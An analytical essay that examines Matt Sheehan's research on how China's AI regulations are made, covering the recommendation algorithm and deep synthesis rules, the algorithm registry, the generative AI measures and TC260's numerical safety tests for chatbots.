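# Matt Sheehan on How China Makes AI Regulations

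## China's first AI rules and the questions Sheehan asked about them

China was the first country to adopt detailed, binding national rules for some of the most common uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The first set took effect in March 2022 and governs recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a user sees. A second set, in force since January 2023, governs "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. By mid-2026 the country had more than half a dozen binding AI rules.

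Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, makes two claims about China's AI rules. The first is that China issues narrow rules aimed at particular uses or problems, rather than one comprehensive AI law like the European Union's. Officials write these rules fast and revise them often, and each new rule borrows tools from earlier ones. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) translates the Chinese government's catchphrase for this approach as "small, fast, flexible". The second claim, which Sheehan (2024) makes in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, is that mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies did most of the work of shaping the rules. He argues that top leaders sometimes give general guidance but have not been the key players, though many people abroad assume that the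 rules come down as edicts from Xi Jinping and the Communist Party leadership.

Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and co-directs its China AI Initiative, according to Carnegie's *Matt Sheehan* page. After several years comparing Chinese and American AI capabilities, Sheehan turned to regulation in 2021. The move was in effect a bet, Sheehan told aiproem in *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, that if China stayed at or near the frontier of AI, its domestic rules would matter well beyond its borders.

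### The papers and their method

Sheehan makes both claims mainly in a series that began in July 2023. In the first paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) announced three papers and gave an overview of the rules and the institutions behind them. The second, from February 2024, analyzes the recommendation algorithm rules and the deep synthesis rules. It ends with the promise of a third paper on the 2023 generative AI measures, which govern services such as chatbots. No third paper has been found. The series therefore has full case histories of two rules but not of the generative AI measures, which Sheehan in 2026 called "by far the most impactful" of China's moves.

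Sheehan calls the method reverse engineering. Sheehan breaks the finished text of a regulation into its terms, concepts and specific requirements, then traces each one back through a four-layer model of Chinese policymaking, which the papers call the policy funnel, to find out who first proposed it and why. The phrase "algorithmic recommendation", for instance, is distinctive enough that Sheehan could establish when Chinese state media began using it and what they were complaining about. Other links come from conversations with advisers who took part in the drafting. The method is also meant to help predict new rules. If certain scholars, committees and newspapers regularly supply the material for them, an observer can watch those sources for early signs of the next one.

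A method that starts from the finished text will tend to miss proposals that were dropped during drafting. For example, the August 2021 draft of the first rule barred platforms from using "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version has no such ban. User tags are labels that a platform attaches to people to decide what to show them. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, records the deletion in the notes to its translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). It would be useful to know who wanted that language removed, but Sheehan's case histories concentrate on what the drafters added.

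Sheehan deliberately keeps the scope narrow too, covering only national policy documents that explicitly and primarily aim to regulate or govern AI or algorithms. This excludes the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, although it affects anyone who trains a model on personal data. It also excludes local rules, such as those for autonomous vehicles, and national policies meant to stimulate the AI industry. The 2024 paper is narrower still, covering only rules that one agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, drafted for public-facing online algorithms and generative AI.

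These limits are sensible for a detailed study, but they also restrict the second claim. Evidence that Xi did not direct the rules on recommendation feeds does not show who decides about AI subsidies or chips. And a study of rules that one agency drafted will naturally show that agency in the lead. This is less of a problem in the 2023 paper, which also covers documents from the science ministry's expert committee, the cabinet and the party's Central Committee.

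### Two mistakes about Chinese rules

Sheehan wrote the series to counter two common foreign responses to China's AI regulations, neither of which requires reading them. One is to dismiss the regulations as meaningless, on the grounds that Xi and the party can disregard their own rules whenever they like. The other is to use them as a political prop. Sheehan's example is Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, who in 2023 called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival write the rules for AI.

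Sheehan disagrees with those who dismiss China's AI rules. He argues that the requirements change how Chinese companies build their products, and that the effects will spread abroad through default settings in exported technology, including the content controls on language models in Indonesia. Regulators elsewhere can also learn from the structure of a rule while rejecting its content, since a disclosure requirement, for example, can serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight in another.

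The point about exports was a forecast in 2023, and the paper offers little evidence for it. The point about companies has better support. Sheehan reported in 2026 that some Chinese firms had waited several months for regulators to clear their generative models, and that others had looked at the requirements and moved to industrial applications instead.

Sheehan grants that people who dismiss the regulations are partly right. He says the regulations give Chinese citizens meaningful protection from companies but no equivalent protection from the party-state, the combined institutions of the Communist Party and the government. So those who dismiss the rules and those who take them seriously are largely talking about different things. Critics can fairly say that the rules do not restrain the party, but that does not mean they fail to restrain Tencent or ByteDance.

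China remains a political prop, though by 2026 American politicians were using it to argue the opposite. In May 2026 President Donald Trump called off signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, telling reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. After Trump signed a slimmer version in June, Sheehan replied that China had spent four years under the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world and had largely caught up with the United States in that time. Sheehan is using China to make an American argument too, but he adds that regulation did not cause China to catch up.

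### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is the central agency in this story. Its main task since its founding in 2014 has been controlling online content, though it has also taken on cybersecurity and data policy. It is formally "one organization with two nameplates", part of the party bureaucracy and also a government body. Sheehan told aiproem that the CAC has historically been the "bad cop" of Chinese technology policy, the agency that calls companies in to tell them what they are doing wrong.

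The CAC published the drafts of both early AI rules alone, then had other agencies co-sign the final versions. Sheehan reads this as a way to win support within the bureaucracy and strengthen enforcement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecommunications and the industrial use of technology, signed both rules, as did the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the top antitrust authority, signed only the first.

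The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) signed neither. This is a little surprising, because MOST had led earlier AI policy. People familiar with the process told Sheehan that it largely drafted the 2017 national AI plan, and an expert committee connected to it issued ethical principles in 2019 and 2021. But MOST handles research and development, so it is not well suited to regulating news feeds. Since 2023, the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning agency, has also gained influence. In the aiproem interview, Sheehan said the leadership had asked it to coordinate AI policy and balance the CAC's concern with control against economic growth.

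The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, and the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, sit above the ministries. Neither took part in making the two early rules, which are ministerial regulations and rank below statutes. Both would have to act before China could have a national AI law.

### What the first two rules require

The table relies on DigiChina's translation for the first rule and on the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) for the second.

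| | Recommendation algorithm rules | Deep synthesis rules |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Signed | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Signatories | CAC, MIIT, MPS, SAMR | CAC, MIIT, MPS |
| Content | Promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of hot topics; no fake news | No fake news or illegal content; review what users enter and what the system produces |
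| Users | Offer a way out of personalised recommendations; let users delete their tags; explain algorithms with a major effect on a user's interests | Check users' real identities; remind users to get consent from people whose face or voice they edit |
| Prices | No unreasonable differences in price based on a consumer's habits or preferences | None |
| Workers | Protect pay and rest where an algorithm assigns the work | None |
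| Labels | Label unmarked synthetic content before it spreads further | Mark all output; add a conspicuous label where the public might be misled |
| Security assessments | For services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people | For tools that edit faces or voices, or that touch on national security or the nation's image; also for new functions able to sway opinion |

Both rules also oblige providers whose services can influence public opinion to file their algorithms with a government registry.

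The first rule defines "recommendation" broadly. The definition covers search filters, ranking, content generation and the dispatching systems that tell couriers where to go next, which is how worker protection fits into a regulation about online feeds. The rule also includes special provisions for minors and the elderly, and bans algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Much of the language about content is ideological and vague, such as the requirement that providers spread "positive energy", which is impossible to measure. Other duties are quite concrete, such as the requirement for a mechanism that lets staff manually intervene in what the algorithm promotes.

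Some of the protections are weaker than a summary suggests. Sheehan lists a user's right to turn off algorithmic recommendations. In DigiChina's translation, the provider can offer either an off switch or an option that does not target the user's individual characteristics, so a platform could choose the second and still rank everything by algorithm. Consent under the deep synthesis rules is similarly indirect. The company that supplies a face-editing tool has to prompt its user, who then has to notify the person in the picture and get that person's agreement.

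The penalties are also weak. Under the first rule, officials begin with a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum was about 16,000 US dollars at the time, which is very little for a large platform. The fine applies only to some duties, such as those on user rights and filing. Other laws and regulations set the penalties for violating the provisions on content, prices and workers. The deep synthesis rules set no fines of their own.

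A company has more to fear from an interruption of its business. Under the first rule, officials can order a provider to suspend updates. Under the second, they can ask it to stop registering users when they find a serious security risk. App stores must also check whether a deep synthesis service has completed its security assessment and filing. They must act against services that break the rules, if necessary by removing them, which would cost a company far more than 100,000 yuan.

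The second rule grew out of worries about deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI), but it covers more than deepfakes. Its definition of deep synthesis includes "question-and-answer dialogues", so its text already covered chatbots when the three agencies signed it, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Why China regulates AI

Sheehan finds three main motives behind the rules and one minor one. Control of information comes first, and political and social stability depends on it. The best evidence is that regulators began with systems that spread and fabricate online content, well before industrial or scientific ones. The timing also fits, since both rules took shape between 2020 and late 2022, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a "Crackdown Era" in which the party reasserted control over technology companies.

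The second motive is to deal with the social, ethical and economic harms of AI, which Sheehan thinks foreigners often overlook. He describes the academics, journalists and officials who work on these questions in China as much like their counterparts elsewhere, except that some topics are taboo and many remedies are ruled out. The main evidence for this motive is the worker provision, which is fairly persuasive because couriers' rest breaks have no obvious connection to censorship. But a party that prizes stability also has reason to calm public anger about working conditions, so the provision may reflect concern about unrest as well as concern for workers.

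China also wants to lead the world in AI itself, a goal its 2017 plan set for 2030. This goal mostly limits how far China pursues the other two motives, since overly strict rules would hold the industry back. It had little visible effect on the two early rules. Sheehan sees it most clearly in the debate over the draft generative AI measures, when Chinese scholars and companies argued about how much control a young industry could withstand.

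The minor motive is to lead the world in governing AI. American politicians talk as if this were a major motive, and Chinese officials do take pride in having moved early. Sheehan calls it a "nice-to-have", a small bonus for Chinese business and soft power. Part of the evidence is again what China chose to regulate. A government eager to set the global agenda would be unlikely to start with recommendation algorithms, which played little part in international debates on AI governance, or with "deep synthesis", a term unknown outside China. The first rule does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", as the Chinese text on DigiChina confirms.

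The missing words prove little on their own, because officials regulating a feature of websites and apps had no need to mention AI, whatever their wider ambitions. Sheehan's conversations with Chinese policy analysts are stronger evidence, although the analysts are unnamed and outsiders cannot check what they said. The analysts said that going first made the work harder. The European Union was already debating its AI Act when China began work on these rules, and the analysts had hoped to study the result before writing their own. The EU moved too slowly, so they had to go ahead without a model.

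## How two rules were made, 2016 to 2022: the four layers of the policy funnel

Sheehan divides the policy funnel into four layers. "Real-world roots" are the economic, political, social and technological conditions behind a rule. A change in them, such as a new kind of app, creates the need for regulation, and the same conditions limit how regulators can respond. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology then act as a filter, determining whether officials see the change as a problem and, if so, what sort. In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over remedies. Finally, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of those proposals into binding text.

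Sheehan says the layers of the funnel are porous and that proposals "pinball" back and forth between them. The order and weight of the layers also vary from issue to issue. For AI, he thinks most of the activity has been in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies. Chinese scholars have almost no room to argue about Taiwan, for example, but they have more room on AI because the rules are technical and new, and ministries and state-owned companies have not spent decades building up interests to defend.

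### A news app without an editor

The recommendation algorithm rules go back to a dispute over a news app. ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, launched Toutiao ("Headlines") in 2012. Its software picked stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that matched people with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. He did not want to teach users values and saw no need for an editor-in-chief.

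The remark was badly timed, because Xi had demanded in February that official media serve the party. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied without naming Toutiao, insisting that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 the paper's website ran three articles on consecutive days. One blamed algorithms for the spread of vulgar content, another complained that they trapped readers in an "information cocoon", and the last attacked Toutiao over copyright and called for better regulation.

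Regulators began to act before anyone had worked out what better regulation would contain. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app replaced its default feed of social news with a channel named after Xi's slogan of a "new era". In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. Zhang apologised publicly.

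Some of the complaints were fair. An employee of a different news app told Sheehan that whenever monthly users dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds. But Sheehan thinks the main issue was who decides what Chinese people read. The party could always hold an editor responsible for promoting a story, and Toutiao had handed that decision to software. Qu and Shen, in *Controlling hearts and minds*, also describe the crackdown on content algorithms as a matter of party authority.

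### Face swaps

Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when a user known as "Face Change Bro" replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi, in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and its maker removed it and apologised within two days. Chinese journalists covering deepfakes relied heavily on American research. One newspaper cited an explainer from Carnegie, Sheehan's employer.

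In April a subcommittee of the legislature announced language for the civil code that banned using digital fabrication to violate someone's rights to their likeness, and said that "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping. Sheehan describes these as amendments that the legislature adopted that June, and uses the episode to show how fast the party-state responds. His description cannot be quite right, because China did not yet have a civil code to amend. Xinhua's *Chinese lawmakers deliberate personality rights section in draft civil code* (2019) describes lawmakers at the second reading of a draft section, and the legislature did not pass the full code until May 2020. The drafters reacted within two months, but their language took more than a year to become binding law.

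In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Critics worried about privacy and misinformation, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director how the agency would regulate it. The danger of fabricated images was as clear to Chinese officials as to officials elsewhere, so there was little ideological debate, and party doctrine played a much smaller role than it had with Toutiao.

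### From punishments to rules

Early in 2019 the CAC had asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance for help with both subjects. Several ministries had created the alliance in 2017, and its members were companies, universities and state institutions. The alliance formed a "Cyberspace Technical Committee" led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT. Sheehan reconstructs the committee's first year from a slide deck the alliance put online in 2020.

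The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms for companies to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and promote a healthy online culture. It also wrote technical requirements for news recommendation, which the alliance had turned into a certificate by 2020. Its work on deepfakes was mostly gathering information, and in January 2020 it asked companies to describe software for making or detecting them. Sheehan credits the committee with teaching the CAC about the technology and giving it somewhere to try out ideas, but he does not trace particular articles of the later rules to the committee.

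In November 2019, before the committee had finished, the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video that banned using deep learning to make fake news and required labels on fabricated recordings. Sheehan thinks these rules were probably a rushed response to Zao, and they did not make clear which applications they covered. Much broader rules on online content followed a month later, sorting material into encouraged, discouraged and illegal. Platforms had to use their recommendation systems to promote the encouraged kind and respect users' right to make selections, though the text did not explain what that meant.

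The pandemic slowed the process in the first half of 2020. In December, the party's Central Committee issued an outline of legal priorities for the next five years, which listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among many internet problems that needed rules.

Sheehan reads this as a success for the CAC in getting its own topics onto the party's list, though to an outsider it looks like an order from the top that the CAC then carried out. The dates support him, since the CAC had commissioned work on both topics almost two years earlier. But there is no direct account of how the items got into the outline, and because the CAC is itself part of the party bureaucracy, lobbying the leadership is not clearly distinct from serving it.

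### How the CAC drafts a rule

Most of the drafting happens behind closed doors. Sheehan gives this sequence, which both rules appear to have followed:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus, of which there are more than a dozen, writes a draft.
2. The other CAC bureaus comment on it.
3. Other ministries and agencies comment.
4. The CAC publishes the draft and invites comments from companies, experts and citizens.
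5. The ministries and agencies comment again on a revised version.
6. The CAC publishes the final text, sometimes with other agencies as co-signatories.

The CAC has few specialists in the technical and legal sides of AI, so it consults outside experts throughout, and may consult over one hundred on a single rule. Some only offer an opinion, while others write parts of the text. The choice of experts depends partly on which bureau is in charge, because each bureau head has their own contacts. The published text does not name the bureau, but observers can often infer it from the office that collects public comments. For both rules, this seems to have been the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law.

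The public part of making the recommendation algorithm rules was quick. The CAC took comments on the August 2021 draft until 26 September and approved a revised text on 16 November, about six weeks before the four agencies signed it.

The maximum fine rose from 30,000 yuan in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) to 100,000 yuan in the final version. The drafters also added protections for the elderly and a ban on algorithmic fake news. The final version only encourages making rankings easier to understand, which the draft had required. The texts do not show who asked for which change.

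The final version added an article against monopolistic behaviour. DigiChina and Sheehan both connect it with SAMR, the antitrust authority, which joined as a signatory after the draft came out. This is plausible, but Article 13 of the draft already barred platforms from using algorithms for "self-preferencing" and "improper competition", so SAMR probably expanded the subject into its own article rather than introducing it.

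### Delivery workers and Article 20

By 2020 about six million people in China delivered food for a living, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set deadlines and determined pay, and the companies often tuned them to minimize both delivery time and pay. Sociologists such as Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had spent years surveying the couriers. They drew partly on American scholarship, including the anthropologist Nick Seaver's work on algorithms as a form of culture.

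In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long article based on this research. It described couriers who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet their deadlines, and some who died. The article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as shifting the burden onto the customer. State media joined the criticism, and one television anchor called for more government oversight.

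On 7 July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month SAMR, the CAC and five other agencies told platforms to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC published its draft rules in August.

Worker protection was in the rules from the first public version, the August draft, though Sheehan's 2024 paper is inconsistent about this. In one passage he lists Article 20, the worker provision, among the additions made between the draft and the final version, and in another he writes that the draft already included it. In DigiChina's translation of the draft, Article 17 requires platforms that dispatch workers to improve their algorithms for orders, pay, hours and rewards, and to protect workers' rights and interests. Later rounds of consultation made the provision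 more specific, and the final version, where it became Article 20, names the rights to pay and rest.

Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry over it led to the provision, Article 17. For a closed process, this is good evidence, though they are anonymous and may like a story in which public debate matters. But it does not show that the *Renwu* article was enough by itself. Delivery workers had been striking, and Xi was promoting "common prosperity", a campaign to narrow the wealth gap. The State Council, China's cabinet, had also asked for much the same thing seven weeks before the draft appeared, so a CAC official could have written the provision simply to comply.

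The article may well be why the cabinet acted. In that case the journalists and sociologists did shape the rule, but partly through the top of the government, which makes it a less clear example of rulemaking from below. Sheehan's diagram of the rule's origins includes the strikes, Xi's campaign and the agencies' July guidance, with a note that the connecting lines do not necessarily show causation.

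The companies responded. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan has told the government that its system calculates four delivery times and picks the longest. Sheehan does not establish whether couriers' lives improved, and anecdotal evidence suggests that the work is still gruelling. A magazine and some sociologists could take part in the world of ideas, but the workers' own organisers could not, and police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes over the same period.

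### "Deep synthesis"

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and large games and video businesses, had plans for AI-generated content and reason to fear a rule against "deepfakes". In a May 2020 report, its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, called the word an unscientific label that stigmatised a whole technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference, but it urged governments not to rush regulation and described benefits in entertainment, education and health care.

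According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before this report. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but the draft the CAC published in January 2022 had "deep synthesis" in its title.

The origin of the term is therefore fairly clear, but nobody has shown how it reached the drafters. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up once other experts were using it. Sheehan calls this a mystery in the body of the paper, though his summary credits companies with "successfully nudging" regulators away from the older word. The evidence supports the more cautious version, because no advisers have vouched for the companies' role as they did for that of the *Renwu* article.

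Tencent may also have ended up with a broader rule than it wanted. To show how useful the technology was, its researchers discussed many things besides face-swapping, and the CAC's definition was similarly broad, covering generated text and image enhancement. Sheehan suggests that the report may have helped produce a milder but wider rule, though he allows that regulators may have planned a wide one anyway. The August 2021 draft of the other rule gives some support to the second possibility, since it already covered "generative or synthetic" algorithms in general and required labels on their output. But the CAC published that draft fifteen months after Tencent's report, so Tencent could have influenced its wording too.

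### Xi's part

Sheehan accepts that Xi can dictate policy when he wants to. Xi gave feedback on plans to crack down on private tutoring, stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, and tied himself personally to the "zero-COVID" lockdowns. But Sheehan gives three reasons to think the AI rules were different. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other areas, but they have not done so for these rules. The rules lack the uncompromising approach to trade-offs that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions. And many provisions can be traced to academics and think tanks. In Sheehan's view, Xi sets the direction, as when he said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and officials work out the details without contradicting him.

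The silence of state media is fairly weak evidence, because the report that Xi decided to stop the Ant listing came from *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article Sheehan links to. The argument from style is weak too, because a leader can take a close interest in a rule and still accept a compromise. The origins of the provisions are better evidence, but the provisions with the best documented origins, such as worker protection, are additions to a rule whose core is content control.

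Xi was more specific on that core than Sheehan's account suggests. On 25 January 2019 he led a session on digital media at the *People's Daily*, attended by all seven members of the party's top committee (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). The full speech is in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *支书参阅* (2019), a newsletter for student party secretaries. In it Xi calls for using "mainstream value orientations" to steer "algorithms", and tells the responsible departments to strengthen the management of new media in accordance with the law. Article 6 of the recommendation algorithm rules uses the same Chinese phrase, requiring providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations". Hong Kong Free Press explains that "mainstream" in party language refers to the party's own priorities, not simply to what most people think.

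Neither of Sheehan's papers mentions this speech. It does not show that Xi micromanaged the rules, since he did not mention couriers, prices or a registry. He may also have been endorsing a line that others had developed, because the *People's Daily* had been demanding human control over algorithms since 2016. But on content he went well beyond a general wish for safe AI. He named the technology, gave the standard it should meet and asked for regulation, nearly three years before the CAC and its partners signed the rule. Xi has stayed interested in controlling online content, and gave another speech on it to a Politburo session in November 2025, which CSET's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025) summarises.

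### What the funnel rules out

If the funnel's layers can come in any order and carry any weight, it is hard to think of a rule that would not fit. With Toutiao, the party objected and regulators punished the company before experts had designed a remedy. With deepfakes, ideology hardly mattered. Even zero-COVID would fit, with nearly all the weight on Xi. The funnel excludes a rule that responds to no outside problem and uses no previously discussed idea, but such rules must be rare in any country. It is more useful as a checklist of places to look for a rule's origins, and Sheehan calls it a conceptual framework for a process that is often ad hoc.

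Sheehan also claims that most of the work on AI rules has happened in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies. This claim would be doubtful if, for example, the leadership regularly returned drafts with changes that no expert or ministry had proposed, or if experts' proposals succeeded only when leaders already wanted the same thing. Reverse engineering cannot test the second possibility because it tends to miss discarded proposals. Testing it would require a record of which suggestions from the hundred or more experts the CAC rejected, and the CAC has not published one.

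## Targeted rules that reuse the same tools, 2021 to 2026: the algorithm registry and generative AI

Sheehan's other main claim is about the form of China's AI rules. In 2023 Sheehan identified three features shared by the recommendation algorithm rules, the deep synthesis rules and the draft generative AI measures. First, regulators start from algorithms, so companies have to disclose individual algorithms to the government. Second, each rule gives officials tools and know-how that help with the next one. Third, the rules are vertical, meaning each covers a group of related applications, and iterative, meaning regulators issue another rule if one proves inadequate.

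Governments can instead regulate training data or computing power, or specify what a finished product must not do and leave the method to the developer. They can also write a horizontal law like the European Union's AI Act, which tries to cover all uses of the technology. Sheehan treats the difference between vertical and horizontal rules as a matter of degree, and China's early rules are broad for vertical ones.

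Sheehan concedes that the iterative approach can confuse companies trying to comply. Some have had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it. He reports that Chinese regulators see this confusion as an acceptable downside of regulating a fast-changing technology.

### Where the registry came from

The algorithm registry is the best test of these claims, because all three rules used it. China has long had filing systems of this kind, called *beian*, for things as varied as construction projects and car colours. They are meant to give the government a record, and officially they are not licences. The CAC had already set one up for blockchain services in 2019.

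The earliest public call Sheehan found for an algorithm registry dates from 2016. A student had died after a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. At a forum on the case, the legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry, neither regulators nor the public could know whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. In 2019 Liu went further, calling for companies to disclose their algorithms publicly.

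Another possible source is New York City, where the mayor had ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used to make decisions. While the CAC was consulting experts on the recommendation algorithm rules, one of them brought up the resulting directory. Its entries look much like the public part of the Chinese registry, with a basic description of what each algorithm does and sometimes of its training data. One entry describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their students' achievement with a projection.

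Neither origin is certain. Liu had the idea early, but Sheehan does not show that it reached the drafters. The drafters knew of the New York example, but any two basic algorithm registries would look similar. With so many filing systems already in place, the CAC may not have needed a model. The evidence is weaker than for the worker provision, where advisers named the magazine article that prompted it.

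### What companies file

Providers must file if their algorithms have "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". The rules do not define these phrases, and many companies were unsure whether the rules covered them. The first batch of filings, which the CAC published in August 2022, ranged from search filters to apps recommending parenting tips.

Under the recommendation algorithm rules, a company must file the algorithm's name, type and use within ten working days of starting the service, along with a report assessing its security. The CAC publishes only a fraction of what it collects, citing trade secrets. Sheehan learned more about the filings from screenshots in the filing website's user manual. Companies also have to list the datasets they trained the algorithm on and state whether the input data include biometric or identity information.

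Officials did not necessarily understand the information they received. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting at which CAC officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so ByteDance's representatives used metaphors and simplified language. He considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because regulators find out what they do not know and whom to ask. That is reasonable, but this early meeting is not evidence of how much officials learned.

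### ChatGPT and the generative AI measures

The deep synthesis rules technically covered chatbots, but the CAC decided within months that they were not enough. The rules require labels, which are useful on a fake video that people might take for real but do much less about a chatbot that gives false or politically unacceptable answers. The rules also apply only to services provided over the internet, which leaves out generative AI running offline.

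In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that again covered almost the same applications. It would have required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and that the data did not infringe intellectual property rights. The content they generated would also have had to be "true and accurate". No developer could have guaranteed any of this, because companies train large language models on text from millions of websites and the models sometimes make things up.

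The final measures came out in July and took effect on 15 August. Providers now had to take effective steps to improve the data's quality, including its truth and accuracy, instead of guaranteeing that it was true and accurate. The measures also exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

Scholars had argued for changes like these in articles and at roundtables, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Technology companies lobbied more quietly, especially Baidu, which had released its chatbot to a limited group of users a month before the draft. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second of seven agencies to sign the final text, after the CAC.

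The relaxing of the draft fits Sheehan's view that experts and companies shape the rules. But the leadership also had reason to want looser rules. ChatGPT had shown that China was behind in AI, the economy was weak, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The critics may have persuaded the government to relax the draft, or they may mainly have shown it how to do so.

### From filing to approval

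The July measures told providers to meet their existing filing duties but did not explicitly change the registry. In practice, Sheehan writes, regulators began treating the filing more like a licence, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. At first, companies and officials settled what counted as safe enough through informal exchanges.

Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, also find that the Chinese registry works as approval before a product reaches the market. Their study, for the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, compares it with Britain's register of algorithms used in government. They analysed laws, official guidance and filing templates from both countries, then counted and classified the published entries. In China they found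 two filing tracks:

| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation, search, content filtering, ranking, scheduling and generative AI services | Large generative models |
| Process | Entirely online | Online, plus meetings with the local CAC office |
| Extra documents | None | Service agreement, data annotation rules, list of blocked keywords, test questions |
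| Review | Procedural check | Repeated consultation, testing and evaluation |
| Legal basis | Clear | None explicit for the offline part |

"Approval" describes the large-model track much better than the one for recommendation algorithms. The check on a recommendation algorithm is procedural, and the rules let the company file after launch, so it is still fairly close to an ordinary *beian*. Pi and colleagues nevertheless describe filing in general as a condition of market access, and companies have reason to treat it that way because some app stores now require an algorithm's registration number before they list a new app.

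The large-model track is a bigger change, and regulators made it without an explicit legal basis for its most demanding part. This shows how flexible a reusable tool can be, but it also means a company waiting for clearance cannot find the procedure in the rules.

### The tests

Companies got a clearer idea of what regulators wanted in October 2023, when TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a draft set of tests. Sheehan summarises it as allowing less than 4 percent objectionable content in each training dataset and requiring more than 90 percent acceptable answers to sensitive prompts. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) differs slightly on the first figure, applying the 4 percent limit to a sample from all the training data together. The limit for a single source was 5 percent, and companies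 had to blacklist any source that exceeded it.

The committee kept these figures in the final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), but relaxed the wording on accuracy, much as the CAC had done the previous summer. The draft said that generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", but in the final version the committee asks companies to use technical measures to reduce errors. It also lets a company that fails a requirement explain what it has done so far and how it plans to comply.

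The current version is a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot and is considering a web forum as one source of training data. The main numerical tests would work like this:

1. The company samples the forum before collecting anything. If 60 posts out of 1,000 contain "illegal and unhealthy" material, that is 6 percent, and the company cannot use the forum. At 40 posts it can go ahead, but it has to check again after collecting the data.
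2. Reviewers read at least 4,000 random items from all the text training data. With a sample of exactly 4,000, no more than 160 can be unacceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that has to pass.
3. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright, and puts at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot. If it uses 1,000, up to 100 answers can be unacceptable. Human reviewers and software each run this test.
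4. The chatbot gets 300 questions it should refuse and has to refuse at least 285. It then gets 300 it should answer and can refuse no more than 15.

The last test stops a company from blocking every political topic. A chatbot should answer some questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the company has to train it to discuss these subjects acceptably.

The 90 percent threshold is less informative than it looks because each company writes its own test questions. A company that writes easy questions will score higher than one that tries hard to make its chatbot misbehave. Regulators can correct for this by running their own tests during the large-model filing, but Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify companies' submissions, or whether they have the capacity to do it well.

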